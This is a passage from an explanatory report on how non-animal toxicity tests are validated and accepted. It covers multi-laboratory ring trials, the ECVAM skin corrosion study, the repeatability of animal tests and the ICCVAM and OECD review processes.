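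A standard formula shows how little the extra laboratories add. If *m* laboratories each test *n* chemicals, and ρ is the correlation between laboratories' results on the same chemical, the data are worth roughly this many independent chemicals:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n \times m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If ρ is 0.8, three laboratories testing 20 chemicals provide about as much information on sensitivity as 23 chemicals tested once each. Ten laboratories would bring this to about 24, and no number of laboratories could bring it above 25. Adding laboratories averages out bad luck and careless work and gives a better estimate of how much laboratories differ, but it can't show how the test would perform on chemicals that nobody tested.

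Published figures don't always show whether results from several laboratories were pooled. The skin-irritation study included 25 irritants, according to *The ECVAM international validation study on in vitro tests*. EPISKIN's reported sensitivity of 74.7% matches 56 correct results out of 75, which suggests that ECVAM pooled the results from three laboratories. The 95% confidence interval is 64% to 83% if those results are treated as 75 separate chemicals, but 55% to 88% if they are treated as 25. The wider interval is more realistic because the laboratories mostly agreed.

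Both versions are probably still too narrow. The formula assumes that the chemicals are a random sample of those the test will be used on, but organisers pick chemicals that are for sale, stable and already well studied.

### The European skin corrosion study

ECVAM's study of skin corrosion tests, which Fentem and colleagues published in 1998, is the best-documented early example of the whole process. Corrosion destroys skin permanently, whereas irritation heals. Regulators traditionally identified corrosive chemicals by putting them on a rabbit's skin for up to four hours.

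In the prevalidation study of 1993 and 1994, two or three laboratories tried each of three tests on 50 coded chemicals, half of them corrosive. One of the tests used Skin², a commercial model of human skin. According to the OECD's account of the study, this test's sensitivity was 64%, 96% and 84% in three laboratories using the same chemicals. This spread suggested that the protocol was too loose and the training inadequate. The reviewers recommended running a full study after the developers refined the methods.

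Selecting and obtaining 60 new chemicals for the full study took almost a year. A subcommittee that included a regulator and the chemical industry accepted only chemicals for which it could get at least one original report of a rabbit study, and it limited the number of strong acids and alkalis. An outside organisation coded and distributed the samples, and the laboratories had to submit their results to ECVAM before anyone broke the code.

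The study compared four tests in 1996 and 1997:

- In the rat skin test, a technician puts the chemical on a disc of skin from a humanely killed rat and measures electrical resistance. A corrosive breaks down the skin's outer barrier, so the resistance falls.
- CORROSITEX is a commercial kit that uses an artificial membrane in place of skin.
- The Skin² test measures cell survival after the chemical has been on the tissue for 10 seconds.
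- EPISKIN also measures cell survival, but after 3 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours, much like the rabbit test. Its prediction model depends on how long the chemical takes to push survival below 35%, as ECVAM's *INVITTOX protocol* explains.

Three laboratories ran each of the rat skin and EPISKIN tests. *The ECVAM prevalidation study on the use of EpiDerm* (Liebsch and colleagues, 2000) lists the three that ran the Skin² test as the chemical company BASF, the contract laboratory Huntingdon Life Sciences and ZEBET, a centre for alternative methods in Berlin.

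Skin² failed because it detected only 43% of the corrosives, although it flagged none of the non-corrosive chemicals. A 10-second exposure was apparently too short for many of the corrosives to cause damage. The US Department of Transportation had already accepted this protocol in 1994 based on the manufacturer's data. A shipper relying on it could have sent more than half of the study's corrosives without a corrosive label.

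CORROSITEX failed because it could test too few kinds of chemical and its predictions weren't good enough. *Corrositex® Assay* reports that a US review panel later concluded that the test could be used on its own for acids, bases and their derivatives in some settings, such as under transport rules.

EPISKIN and the rat skin test both met the criteria the managers had set beforehand. EPISKIN's sensitivity was 81% or 83%, depending on the prediction model, and its specificity was 80%. NICEATM's *Episkin™, EpiDerm™, and Rat Skin Transcutaneous Electrical Resistance (TER)* (2001) reanalysed the data using the majority result for each chemical. On that basis, EPISKIN correctly classified 23 of 28 corrosives and 27 of 32 non-corrosives. (The OECD reports 30 of each.) The 95% Wilson interval for 23 of 28 is 64% to 92%.

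For the rat skin test, NICEATM combined this study with two earlier ones, covering 122 chemicals. The test detected 51 of 54 corrosives and wrongly flagged 20 of 68 noncorrosive chemicals. It missed fewer corrosives than EPISKIN but gave more false warnings.

The OECD and NICEATM describe the agreement between laboratories differently. The OECD puts the concordance at almost 100%. NICEATM reports that each chemical was tested nine times with EPISKIN, three times in each laboratory, and that only 42 of the 60 chemicals got the same classification all nine times. Five chemicals split almost evenly. For the rat skin test, 37 of 60 got the same result in all six runs. Both accounts can be true, because the OECD relied on an analysis that detects consistent differences between laboratories. That analysis wouldn't pick up a borderline chemical whose classification varies at random in every laboratory,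 but the variation would still matter to a company trying to classify the chemical.

The laboratories followed good laboratory practice in full, but nobody audited the study, internally or externally. The 60 chemicals included only three soaps and surfactants, too few to show how EPISKIN performs on such products.

The study's organisers also could not control whether the products they were testing stayed on sale. Production of Skin² stopped in October 1996, in the middle of the study, and EPISKIN's producer also took it off the market. ECVAM had to support a follow-up study to show that EpiDerm could do the same job. The organisers of that study added a one-hour exposure because three minutes alone missed too many corrosives. Three laboratories then tested 24 of the 60 chemicals and got a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%.

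### How many laboratories are enough

Guidance Document 34 sets no minimum number of laboratories. It says three or four are often enough to measure agreement, and that too many add cost and complexity without necessarily improving the science. In practice, a trial with at least three laboratories and a sizeable set of chemicals became the normal route to a guideline.

The national coordinators began revising OECD Guidance Document 34 in 2023. Kovatch (2024), the US national coordinator, speaking for himself in *Updates to OECD Guidance Document 34*, lists among the top priorities whether a multi-laboratory trial is always necessary. He also asks whether checking a test's readiness could replace prevalidation, whether transfer is worth studying twice, and what to do about technologies that are hard to move between laboratories.

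He doesn't take a position, but the statistics above give some support to smaller transfer studies. Estimating accuracy well requires many chemicals and measuring agreement requires several laboratories, so a traditional trial tests every chemical in every laboratory. The invented example took 360 runs, with three laboratories each testing 40 chemicals three times. If one laboratory instead tested 200 chemicals once each, half of them hazardous, and three laboratories tested 12 chemicals three times each, the total would be 308 runs. If sensitivity were again 90%, its interval would narrow from 70–97% to 83–94%. The OECD already allows organisers to assess accuracy in fewer laboratories and to measure agreement on a subset of the chemicals.

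Such a design needs 200 chemicals with good reference data, and ECVAM took almost a year to assemble 60. The accuracy estimate would also depend heavily on one laboratory, which might be unusually skilled.

Jacobs and colleagues, who work mainly for chemical and consumer-goods companies and a UK government agency, reject any proposal to make ring trials optional. They argue that Mutual Acceptance of Data depends on these trials, and that companies need results that will stand up to a legal challenge. The trials needn't take long. The one for KeratinoSens, a skin-allergy test, took less than a year, although the OECD did not adopt the test until 2015.

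Their main evidence is a list of problems that appeared when other laboratories tried the tests. The list includes the stem-cell dishes, the late tissue deliveries and the 54% concordance of MCF-7, a cell test for hormone effects. It is good evidence that written instructions are not enough, but weaker evidence for any particular number of laboratories, because it leaves out the trials that found nothing wrong and doesn't show which problems a smaller study would have missed. For example, one American laboratory would have been enough to expose the problem with the dishes.

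The case of the experienced laboratory with the altered culture plates is a better reason to include a third laboratory. The organisers could identify the outlier because they had three sets of results to compare, whereas two would have shown them only that the results differed.

Three laboratories can still miss uncommon problems. If one competent laboratory in five would struggle with a protocol, a trial with three randomly chosen outside laboratories would include none that struggle about half the time. Choosing laboratories that differ in location, suppliers and experience probably helps more than adding another that resembles the first.

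The two sides disagree less about the number of chemicals. Jacobs and colleagues want ring trials to compare measurements instead of yes-or-no classifications, which would take far fewer chemicals. They cite a test on fish gill cells that five laboratories tried on only six chemicals.

In 1994, 48 laboratories took part in a trial measuring how three chemicals affect the number of young that water fleas produce. For one chemical, the OECD compared ten laboratories' estimates of the concentration that halves this number. The standard deviation was 3.5 micrograms per litre for repeat tests in the same laboratory and 6.2 for tests in different laboratories. Two results should differ by no more than 2.8 times the standard deviation (1.96 times the square root of 2) 95% of the time. That is about 10 micrograms per litre within a laboratory and 17 between laboratories, which the OECD rounds to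 20. A regulator who gets two conflicting studies can use these figures to judge whether the results differ by more than the test's normal variation.

Like the duckweed test, the water-flea test measures harm directly, so its trial needed very few chemicals. For a test on skin cells, at least one laboratory would still have to test many chemicals to learn how often a consistent reading is wrong.

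## Judging a new test against an imperfect animal test

In most validation studies, as in EPISKIN's, a "wrong" result means one that differs from an animal result, although regulators want to know what a chemical does to people or ecosystems. The animal test can mislead them by giving different results when repeated, or by consistently giving a result that is wrong for people.

According to *A framework for establishing scientific confidence in new approach methodologies* (van der Zalm, Barroso and colleagues, 2022), regulators often assumed that animal tests were reproducible and relevant to people without measuring either. New approach methodologies are tests or models, mostly non-animal, offered to replace or supplement traditional animal tests. Staff of the PETA Science Consortium, the European Commission, the OECD and several US agencies wrote the paper. One of its examples is the rabbit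 eye test, which dates from 1944 and which the OECD adopted as a guideline in 1981 without formal validation.

### How often animal tests disagree with themselves

Few of the older animal tests went through a ring trial, so researchers estimate their repeatability from old records. They find chemicals that were tested more than once and count how often the results match. The National Academies' *Building Confidence in New Evidence Streams for Human Health Risk Assessment* (2023), written by a committee for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), lists several such analyses. Luechtefeld and colleagues (2016) studied the rabbit eye test and the mouse local lymph node assay, a skin-allergy test that measures how much immune cells multiply in the lymph nodes near the treated skin. Rooney and colleagues (2021) studied the rabbit skin test. *Human relevance of in vivo and in vitro skin irritation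 tests* (Raabe, Costin and colleagues, 2024) adds a figure for mild and moderate skin reactions.

| Animal test | Data | Result of one test | Repeat tests that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit eye | About 500 chemicals | Negative | 6% |
| Rabbit eye | About 500 chemicals | Severe irritant | 27% |
| Rabbit skin | About 1,000 chemicals, 3,000 studies | Non-irritant | 16% |
| Rabbit skin | Analyses that Raabe and colleagues reviewed | Mild or moderate irritant | More than 50% |
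| Rabbit skin | About 1,000 chemicals, 3,000 studies | Corrosive | 24% |
| Mouse lymph node | 296 chemicals | Any | 14% |

The rabbit tests are fairly repeatable for harmless and very harmful chemicals but poorly repeatable for those in between. If one rabbit study found the company's solvent to be a mild irritant, a second would more likely than not put it in a different category. Some chemicals that caused a moderate reaction in one study caused none in another. Luechtefeld and colleagues concluded that the eye test can't reliably tell mild irritants from non-irritants.

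Most disagreements are between neighbouring categories, as Dumont and colleagues (2016) found for the mouse test in about 500 assays of roughly 100 chemicals. Agreement therefore improves when a scheme has fewer categories. The National Academies concluded that some animal tests have more categories than their repeatability justifies.

Other animal tests also give inconsistent results when repeated. In a set of 2,441 chemicals, repeating the rat test for the dose that kills half the animals gave the same hazard category only 50–60% of the time on average. In the uterotrophic assay, a rodent test for chemicals that act like oestrogen, 18 of 70 chemicals were active in one study and inactive in another. This 26% is not comparable with the figures in the table, because a chemical with ten studies has more chances to produce a conflict than one with two.

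The committee was wary of all these numbers. Speakers at its meetings had chosen the papers, and none was a systematic review, which searches for all the relevant studies and checks their quality. The committee rated all the papers critically low in quality and warned that the results might not apply to other chemicals. Its own search found 71 reviews that might help, and it kept 24 after discarding the weakest. The few with useful data reported moderate to high variation, but their studies used different strains, doses and timing, so some of the variation probably reflected real biological differences.

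Old records also make it hard to separate a test's variability from other differences between studies. Two laboratories may have tested samples with different impurities, or a laboratory may have repeated a study because the first result looked odd. A planned trial with one batch of each chemical might find better agreement. But regulators rely on single studies from different laboratories, so disagreement between those studies still matters.

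### Whether animal results hold for people

The National Academies committee found 32 reviews comparing effects in animals and people and discarded 18 as critically weak. Of the remaining 14, only five concerned environmental chemicals or radiation. One of the best-studied cases was DEHP, a chemical used to soften plastics. Nineteen animal studies and six human studies linked exposure in the womb to a shorter distance between the anus and genitals in males, a sign of disrupted development, but the committee called the agreement moderate. Rat strains responded differently, and the animal studies usually recorded the dose given, whereas the human studies measured traces in the body.

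The committee found that animal tests can generally identify obvious harms such as birth defects, organ damage and cancer, although a chemical may cause tumours in different organs in rats and people. The tests have done less well at detecting harm to the developing brain and the mammary gland. Many are decades old, and their designers were looking for severe effects.

Drugs provide more human data than industrial chemicals. Olson and colleagues (2000) studied 150 drugs that had harmed people and found that 70% of the harms had a counterpart in the same organ system in at least one animal species. Tamaki and colleagues (2013) reported 48% agreement for adverse reactions to 142 drugs approved in Japan. The committee urged caution with these figures too. Both sets include only drugs that people took, and companies would usually have dropped any that looked too dangerous in animals, so neither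 set can show how often an alarming animal result was a false positive.

The committee recommended that the EPA should not use animal tests as the only factor in deciding whether to accept a new test.

### How a perfect test would score

Errors in the animal test lower a new test's score even when the new test is always right. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 chemicals irritate human skin, and that a rabbit test detects 90% of the irritants and clears 90% of the harmless chemicals. A perfect new test would compare with it like this:

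| | Rabbit test positive | Rabbit test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test positive (irritates people) | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| New test negative (harmless to people) | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

The new test agrees with 270 of the 340 positive rabbit results, so the study would report a sensitivity of 79%. Readers would conclude that the test misses about one irritant in five, although it misses none. Its apparent specificity would be 95% (630/660) and its apparent accuracy 90%.

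The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *p* be the share of the study's chemicals that are truly hazardous, *S* the animal test's sensitivity for harm to people, and *C* its specificity. The animal test correctly flags a share *pS* of all the chemicals and wrongly flags a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *C*). A perfect new test is positive for the first group and negative for the second, so:

$$\text{Apparent sensitivity} = \frac{pS}{pS+(1-p)(1-C)}$$

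$$\text{Apparent specificity} = \frac{(1-p)C}{(1-p)C+p(1-S)}$$

The result depends heavily on the mix of chemicals. With the same rabbit test, a perfect test's apparent sensitivity is 90% if half the chemicals are irritants, but only 50% if one in ten is. A perfect test would therefore look worse in a study with a realistic mix, which has few irritants, than in a study with a balanced set.

If a test predicted human reactions perfectly, its apparent sensitivity would equal the share of positive animal results that are true for people. Errors in rabbits could therefore fully explain a disappointing result only if enough of the rabbit irritants were harmless to people. In the European skin-irritation study, EPISKIN detected 74.7% of 25 rabbit irritants and EpiDerm detected 57.3%. For EPISKIN to have been perfect, about 6 of the 25 would have to be harmless to people, and for EpiDerm about 11.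 One of the 25, di-n-propyl disulphide, does irritate rabbits but not people. Explaining all of EpiDerm's misses this way would require about ten more such chemicals, which is a lot to claim without evidence.

This ceiling applies to a test that correctly predicts effects in people. A test that makes the same mistakes as the rabbit test can score above it, and one that copied the rabbit result every time would score 100%. If developers tune a test to rabbit data, they may raise its score while making it worse at protecting people.

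### Using the animal test's repeatability as a benchmark

Using the formula directly requires knowing *S* and *C*, and measuring those requires good human data. Van der Zalm and colleagues suggest using the animal test's repeatability instead. They argue that nobody should expect a new test to predict the animal result better than a repeat of the animal test does.

This is a sensible warning against demanding 95% agreement with a test whose own repeat results agree 80% of the time. As a strict limit it is wrong, because a new test can agree with the animal test more often than the animal test agrees with itself. If the rabbit test in the example is right 90% of the time and makes its errors at random, two rabbit tests of the same chemical are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. A perfect new test agrees with a single rabbit test 90% of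 the time, because only one of the two results can be wrong.

For a test with two possible results that is right with probability *a*, whichever result is correct, the chance *r* that two runs agree is:

$$r = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

If the mouse assay's 86% means that two assays of a chemical agree 86% of the time, each assay matches the usual result in mice about 92% of the time under these assumptions. Repeatability can't reveal whether that usual result is also right for people. If rabbits always react to a chemical that doesn't harm people, repeat tests will agree perfectly but wrongly predict harm to people.

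Better reference data can reduce the random errors. Taking the majority result of three independent rabbit tests would raise the rabbit test's accuracy from 90% to about 97%, and a perfect new test's apparent sensitivity from 79% to 94%. But few chemicals are likely to have three good animal studies. Organisers could keep only chemicals whose repeat results agree. That would exclude many borderline chemicals and make the new test look better than it would be in practice.

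The National Academies were less keen on this benchmark than van der Zalm and colleagues were. They advised the EPA against seeking a single level of animal variability to apply to every new test. Toxicologists usually test young, healthy animals under controlled conditions, which keeps variation down. A test using cells from many people may vary more because people differ, and that variation could help regulators protect the most sensitive people. The committee accepted the benchmark for tests that directly replace an animal test, as in skin allergy, provided the data came from high-quality reviews or planned trials in several laboratories.

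### Human data, biology and combined evidence

Good human data are the best alternative reference, and some exist for skin allergy because researchers have tested volunteers. Van der Zalm and colleagues report a comparison between the mouse assay and several defined approaches, which combine a fixed set of information sources by a fixed rule. The mouse assay correctly predicted whether a chemical caused allergy in people 74% of the time, and the defined approaches did so 76–85% of the time. The mouse assay sorted chemicals correctly into three levels of potency 59% of the time and the defined approaches 55–69%, so some defined approaches did worse than the mouse assay on potency.

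These results matter because they compare both methods with human data. The OECD included human reference data in guideline 497, which covers defined approaches for skin allergy.

For most other effects, there is little human data to compare a new test with, partly because toxicologists try to prevent the exposures that would produce it. ICCVAM's *Validation, Qualification, and Regulatory Acceptance of New Approach Methodologies* (2024) notes that accident reports often give little idea of the dose. ICCVAM still wants developers to look for chemicals with known effects in people, since even a few can provide a rough check.

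A second alternative is to ask how closely a test matches human biology, as Raabe and colleagues do for skin irritation. An irritant gets through the skin's outer barrier and injures the cells beneath, which release signals such as interleukin-1α. Those signals cause blood vessels to widen and leak, and the skin becomes red and swollen. A test on human skin cells can measure the injury and the signals, though not the redness. Rabbit skin does turn red, but it is thinner than human skin and has more hair follicles, through which some chemicals can enter.

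Raabe and colleagues recommend testing pesticides with strategies that use the methods closest to human skin. In a review of eye tests described by van der Zalm and colleagues, Clippinger and colleagues used similar reasoning to conclude that the rabbit eye test is not a valid standard for judging new tests.

A test's biological basis is a reason to expect it to work on chemicals outside the validation study, but it doesn't provide an error rate. A skin-cell test may measure the right kind of injury and still have its cut-off in the wrong place. Raabe and colleagues themselves want more work on measuring the signals cells release, to separate mild irritants from harmless products. ECVAM's committee treated a similar measurement as an adjunct to EPISKIN in 2007.

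Developers can also combine several lines of evidence. To decide whether a reference chemical is hazardous, they might consider repeated animal studies, human cases and the chemical's known mechanism. They can also check whether different tests of the same biological process agree. The EPA accepts such a combination for the first stage of screening chemicals that may act on oestrogen or androgen receptors.

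The approach is especially useful for testing whether chemicals harm the developing brain. Scientists have assessed fewer than 1% of the tens of thousands of chemicals in commerce for this effect, and the animal studies are hard to interpret, so they have assembled a set of cell tests that cover different steps in brain development, such as the growth of nerve fibres. Few chemicals can serve as references for the whole effect, so each test has its own reference chemicals.

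Agreement between tests is weaker evidence when they share a limitation. Some chemicals become harmful only after the body converts them into another substance. If none of the cell tests can carry out that conversion, they may all wrongly indicate that such a chemical is harmless.

### ICCVAM's advice and the case for caution

ICCVAM's 2024 recommendations keep the animal comparison but don't rely on it completely. ICCVAM says developers should compare a new test with the animal test where appropriate, account for how much the animal results vary, and explain conflicts where they can. They should also consider human biology. ICCVAM accepts that a comparison may be unnecessary, for example when a drug acts on a target that animals don't have.

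Under US chemicals law, the EPA must encourage alternatives to animal tests that provide information "of equivalent or better scientific quality and relevance". Regulators have traditionally checked this by comparing new tests directly with animal data. ICCVAM wants validation to allow for the possibility that the new test is right, mainly because a better test will sometimes disagree with the animal test.

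It nevertheless calls the animal comparison "one important line of evidence" and notes that many laws do not allow a new method to be less protective than the old one. For many effects, animal studies are the only broad record available. They also capture processes that are absent from a dish of cells, such as absorption, metabolism and signals between organs. When a complex effect has no well-understood mechanism, comparing a new test with animal results may be the most practical way to find out what the test misses. Participants at a workshop for the National Academies' committee said that most regulators regard animal studies as evidence they can act on, and that some laws require whole-animal studies (National Academies).

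Loosening the comparison also makes it easier to excuse a bad test. In the example with 300 irritants, a perfect test scores 79% because the rabbit test is sometimes wrong. If the rabbit test were always right, a new test that missed 63 of the 300 irritants would also score 79%, and those 63 could go on sale without a warning. The developer could blame the rabbit test in either case, and no one could tell from the score alone whether the developer was right.

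Reviewers therefore need to examine the individual chemicals behind the score. For each chemical that the animal test flagged and the new test cleared, they can check whether a repeat animal study, a human case or a known difference between species supports the new result. The variability of animal tests is too general an explanation, particularly for a severe irritant, because repeating the eye test on such chemicals produced the same result 73% of the time.

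Even this check favours the new test if reviewers look only at disagreements, because further evidence can then raise the new test's measured accuracy but never lower it. Reviewers would miss chemicals that both tests wrongly cleared, so they should also check some of the chemicals on which the tests agreed.

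## From study report to accepted guideline

A validation study produces a report and a set of error rates, but regulators do not yet have to act on them. In the United States, ICCVAM reviews the evidence, and each agency then makes its own decision. Internationally, the aim is an OECD Test Guideline. The mouse local lymph node assay for skin allergy was the first test that ICCVAM reviewed, and it went through both processes. It took just over four years to go from submission to an OECD guideline, even though its developers already had most of their data at the start.

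### How ICCVAM reviews a test

Developers with data can submit a test to ICCVAM, and an agency can nominate one for evaluation. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, nominated several new versions of the mouse test in 2007 (Stokes and Wind, *Recent Progress and Future Directions at NICEATM-ICCVAM*, 2010). Members of the public can also petition ICCVAM to consider a test if they identify the regulation it would affect and provide evidence that it might work. NICEATM's staff then help decide whether there are enough data for a peer review.

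If there are, a working group of federal scientists reads the submission and asks for whatever is missing. It recommends what kinds of experts should sit on the review panel and writes questions for them. ICCVAM's *The Murine Local Lymph Node Assay* (1999) lists the 18 members of the working group for the mouse test. Fifteen came from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EPA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which would later have to decide whether to accept the test. Regulators could therefore ask for the evidence they needed before the panel met.

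The panel consists of outside experts with no financial interest in the result. ICCVAM publishes the submission, invites comments and further data, and holds the panel's meeting in public. The panel judges the test against ICCVAM's criteria for validation and acceptance and writes a report. For the mouse test, the working group then rewrote the protocol to include the panel's changes. ICCVAM sends the report and its own recommendations to the agencies.

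In the Authorization Act of 2000, the U.S. Congress gave each agency 180 days from receiving a recommendation to do two things. The agency must identify any animal test in its rules or guidelines that the new test could replace or supplement, and it must send ICCVAM its findings in writing. ICCVAM publishes the replies. The agency has to adopt the recommendation unless it decides that one of these grounds applies:

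- The test is not biologically relevant enough for the agency's regulatory goal.
- The test would provide less data, or less useful data, than the current one.
- The agency does not ask for testing of that kind of chemical or effect.
- The test does not satisfactorily meet the agency's needs and its mandate from Congress.

The last ground is broad enough to cover most objections an agency might have. The U.S. Code's *Federal agency action* section still contains the same deadline and exceptions.

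Agencies seem to time their replies to the 180-day deadline. On 30 June 2011, the director of the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) asked agencies to review the use of the mouse test for ranking how strongly chemicals cause allergy. The EPA's reply (2011) is dated 29 December, 182 days later, and the FDA's (2012) followed in the first week of January. But the Act sets no time limit for the working group, the panel, or an agency that agrees with a recommendation and then has to rewrite its own guideline.

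In Europe, too, the evidence for a test gets independent peer review. ECVAM's scientific advisory committee, which endorsed EPISKIN in 2007, reviews the evidence and gives an opinion on whether the test is valid. The American and European reviewers sometimes contribute to each other's work. For example, ICCVAM sent the committee recommendations when it reviewed four cell tests for eye irritation, according to Stokes and Wind. Once the committee endorses a test, the European Commission can propose an OECD guideline to bring the test under Mutual Acceptance of Data.

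### The mouse test in the United States

In the guinea pig tests that regulators already accepted, technicians expose the animals to a chemical repeatedly and then check whether their skin reacts. This takes three to four weeks. The mouse test measures an earlier step in the allergic reaction. A technician puts the chemical on the ears of four or five mice for three days, lets them rest for two, and then removes the lymph nodes that drain the ears. A radioactive marker shows how much the immune cells have multiplied. If the reading is at least three times that in untreated mice, the chemical counts as an allergen. The mice never develop a rash, so the test causes them much less distress.

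Ian Kimber of the chemical company Zeneca thought of the test and developed it with Frank Gerberick of Procter & Gamble and David Basketter of Unilever. They proposed it to ICCVAM in 1997 and submitted the evidence in January 1998. ICCVAM announced the review that July, and a panel of 14 experts from four countries met in Maryland on 17 September.

The panel had data on 209 chemicals. The mouse test agreed with the guinea pig tests on 86% of the 126 chemicals tested both ways. This didn't show which result was right when they disagreed, so the panel also compared each with human data. The mouse test was correct for 72% of 74 chemicals and the guinea pig tests for 73% of 62. The panel concluded that the mouse test was at least as good as the guinea pig tests at identifying moderate and strong allergens. The human comparison was only rough, because the panel had not examined in depth which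 of the chemicals really were human allergens.

The panel unanimously recommended the mouse test as a full alternative to the guinea pig tests, provided the protocol changed in nine ways. The most important changes concerned how laboratories decide whether a result is positive. The developers had relied on the threefold increase, but the panel wanted laboratories to consider statistical significance and the response at different doses as well. Laboratories would therefore have to identify each mouse, measure its lymph nodes separately instead of pooling tissue from the whole group, and run a statistical analysis.

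Several of the other changes dealt with errors that laboratories might not notice. A toxic dose can suppress the immune response and make an allergen look harmless, so laboratories would weigh the mice at the start and end of each study. They would also test a known allergen of moderate strength each time to show that the test was working. They could use only female mice of the CBA strain until someone had compared other strains and both sexes. The developers' name for the lymph nodes was not a standard anatomical term, so the panel asked for a picture to stop laboratories removing the wrong ones. The remaining change gave laboratories a choice of two radioactive markers.

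These changes probably made the test more dependable, but they also meant the panel had approved a slightly different test from the one that had produced the data. Most of the existing results came from pooled tissue, so nobody could apply the new statistical requirement to them, and the accuracy figures describe how the test performed under the old rule.

The panel also asked for audits of at least three of the validation studies. Booker (2000), in *Alternative Tests Make the Grade*, explains that the developers had produced many of the data for publication and had not prepared formal, audited reports showing that the laboratories followed good laboratory practice. The panel found that the test missed some weak allergens and metals and wrongly flagged some strong irritants as allergens, and it noted that the developers had submitted no data on mixtures.

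NIEHS sent the panel's results to the EPA on 16 February 1999 and received a reply on 19 October, according to ICCVAM's *1998 Peer Review Panel Meeting* page. The reply took eight months, but the 180-day deadline did not exist yet. On 28 December, NIEHS announced in *A Big Step in Reducing Animal Testing* (1999) that the EPA, the FDA, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration would accept results from the test in most cases. The whole American process had taken just under two years.

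The EPA took another three years to add the test to its own guideline. It published a draft in September 2001, sent it to its scientific advisory panel that December, and announced the final version in *Revised Final Health Effects Test Guideline; Skin Sensitization; Notice of Availability* (2003). The same panel had reviewed the mouse test as a screening method in 1996. Including ICCVAM's, the test had three expert reviews in about five years, even though one of ICCVAM's purposes is to avoid duplicated effort between agencies.

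In October 1999, ICCVAM used what it had learned from its first two reviews, of the mouse test and the CORROSITEX skin-corrosion test, to revise its instructions for submissions. The revised instructions specified what data it would need and how to organise them. ICCVAM encouraged developers to read the instructions while planning their studies, when they could still collect any missing data.

### The OECD's yearly calendar

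Only a member country, the European Commission or the OECD's secretariat can propose an OECD guideline, so a company cannot do it alone, according to *Scientific concepts and methods for moving persistence assessments into the 21st century* (Davenport, Curtis‐Jackson and colleagues, 2022). The OECD's *Standard Project Submission Form* therefore tells developers to contact their national coordinator first. In 2026, for example, the PETA Science Consortium joined with the United States to propose a guideline for a test of airway irritation on laboratory-grown human tissue, according to the International Council on Animal Protection in OECD Programmes, or ICAPO (2026). A proposal has to include a work plan with milestones and indicate whether the project needs a group of experts.

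The coordinators meet once a year, usually in April, according to the OECD's *National co-ordinators of the Test Guidelines programme*. They decide which proposals go onto the work plan and whether to approve the drafts that are ready. Between meetings, experts nominated by the coordinators work on the drafts. Industry, environmental groups and animal-protection groups also contribute. The OECD posts drafts online for comment, with a deadline for each round, and the experts then review the comments.

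The OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021) says that a group of experts on environmental tests met in October 2020 to discuss comments on two drafts, one for a test on zebrafish embryos and one for a test on fish gill cells. Both drafts went to the coordinators for approval six months later, in April 2021. The OECD's higher committees and Council then approve guidelines fairly quickly. In 2025, the coordinators met in early April and the OECD announced the new and updated guidelines on 25 June (Slankster-Schmierer, 2025, *OECD Releases 2025 Test Guideline Programme Updates*).

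Davenport and colleagues estimate that adoption takes at least two years even when a test needs no further validation studies, and that developing a guideline from start to finish often takes more than ten years. ICAPO puts the usual time on the work plan at one to three years.

The yearly meeting probably accounts for much of the two-year minimum. If the coordinators accept a proposal in April 2027, the draft would normally come up for approval in April 2028 at the earliest, and the OECD would publish the guideline that summer. Someone also has to write the proposal and win a country's support before the first meeting, which could easily take another six months. If the experts need a few more weeks after the April 2028 meeting to agree on one paragraph, the guideline may have to wait until the 2029 meeting.

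Adoption can take less than two years, however. ICCVAM submitted a revised guideline for the mouse test in June 2009, and the OECD adopted the update 13 months later, on 22 July 2010 (OECD, *Skin Sensitization*, 2010). But the test already had a guideline, and an international panel had met twice to review the changes before ICCVAM submitted them.

The original guideline took longer. The UK's Department of Health had given ICCVAM's reviewers a draft OECD guideline for the mouse test as background, so work on one had started before the American review ended. ICCVAM's *Recommended Protocol for the Murine Local Lymph Node Assay* (2001) combined that draft with the developers' protocol and the panel's changes. The OECD adopted guideline 429 (*Skin Sensitisation*, 2002) on 24 April 2002, more than three and a half years after the panel's meeting and more than two years after the American agencies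 accepted the test. In the meantime, a company could use the mouse test in the United States, but Mutual Acceptance of Data did not oblige any other country to accept the study.

### Why agencies did not always use recommended tests

NIEHS's director Birnbaum (2013) recalls in *15 Years Out* that ICCVAM's founders hoped joint review would make agencies accept new tests much faster and in the same way. By one measure they succeeded. Stokes and Wind count 27 tests that ICCVAM helped evaluate and that national or international authorities had accepted or endorsed by 2009. Seventeen of them used no animals.

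That count makes ICCVAM's influence look greater than it was. Stokes directed NICEATM, so he was describing the results of his own programme. He and Wind include tests that ICCVAM only contributed to, and they count five similar blood-cell tests for fever-causing contaminants separately. They also count official acceptance, which does not show that anyone stopped using the animal test. The count also does not show how many recommendations agencies left unused, the concern the National Academies reported in 2017.

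An agency may accept a new test and still keep the old one. In its 2003 guideline, the EPA accepted the mouse test and both of the main guinea pig tests. Companies had a reason to switch to the mouse test, which was faster and could be cheaper, but those whose laboratories had used guinea pigs for years could keep using them.

The agencies also had good reasons for caution. Even if a panel finds that a test works for most chemicals, it may not work for the particular products an agency regulates. The EPA warned that the mouse test might not suit some metal compounds, large proteins, strong irritants, or liquids that run off a mouse's ear. It recommended a guinea pig test where the mouse test would not work or might give unreliable results. ICCVAM's recommendation would have been of little use to an agency that mainly regulated such products.

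The Authorization Act encourages this caution because it requires agencies to promote an alternative only if its data are at least equivalent to those from existing tests. An agency's scientists could therefore agree with ICCVAM's panel that a test was valid and still conclude that it did not provide what their own law required. After a joint review has settled whether laboratories get consistent results, a pesticide regulator and a drug regulator still have to judge separately whether those results meet their different needs.

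Caution doesn't fully explain the repeated reviews. An agency that helped write a panel's questions should need a specific reason to put the same test through another full review. The EPA may have had such a reason for its second advisory panel, since ICCVAM was recommending the mouse test as a replacement and the first panel had considered it only for screening. But the second panel reviewed mostly the same evidence.

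Around 2013, NIEHS changed NICEATM's role. The centre would still support ICCVAM, but it would also do computing and data analysis for Tox21, a group of federal agencies that use automated tests to screen large numbers of chemicals quickly. The National Academies list other new tasks, including publishing analyses of data from new tests and giving information to developers, regulators and companies. ICCVAM narrowed its work to projects with a reasonable chance of success within one to five years.

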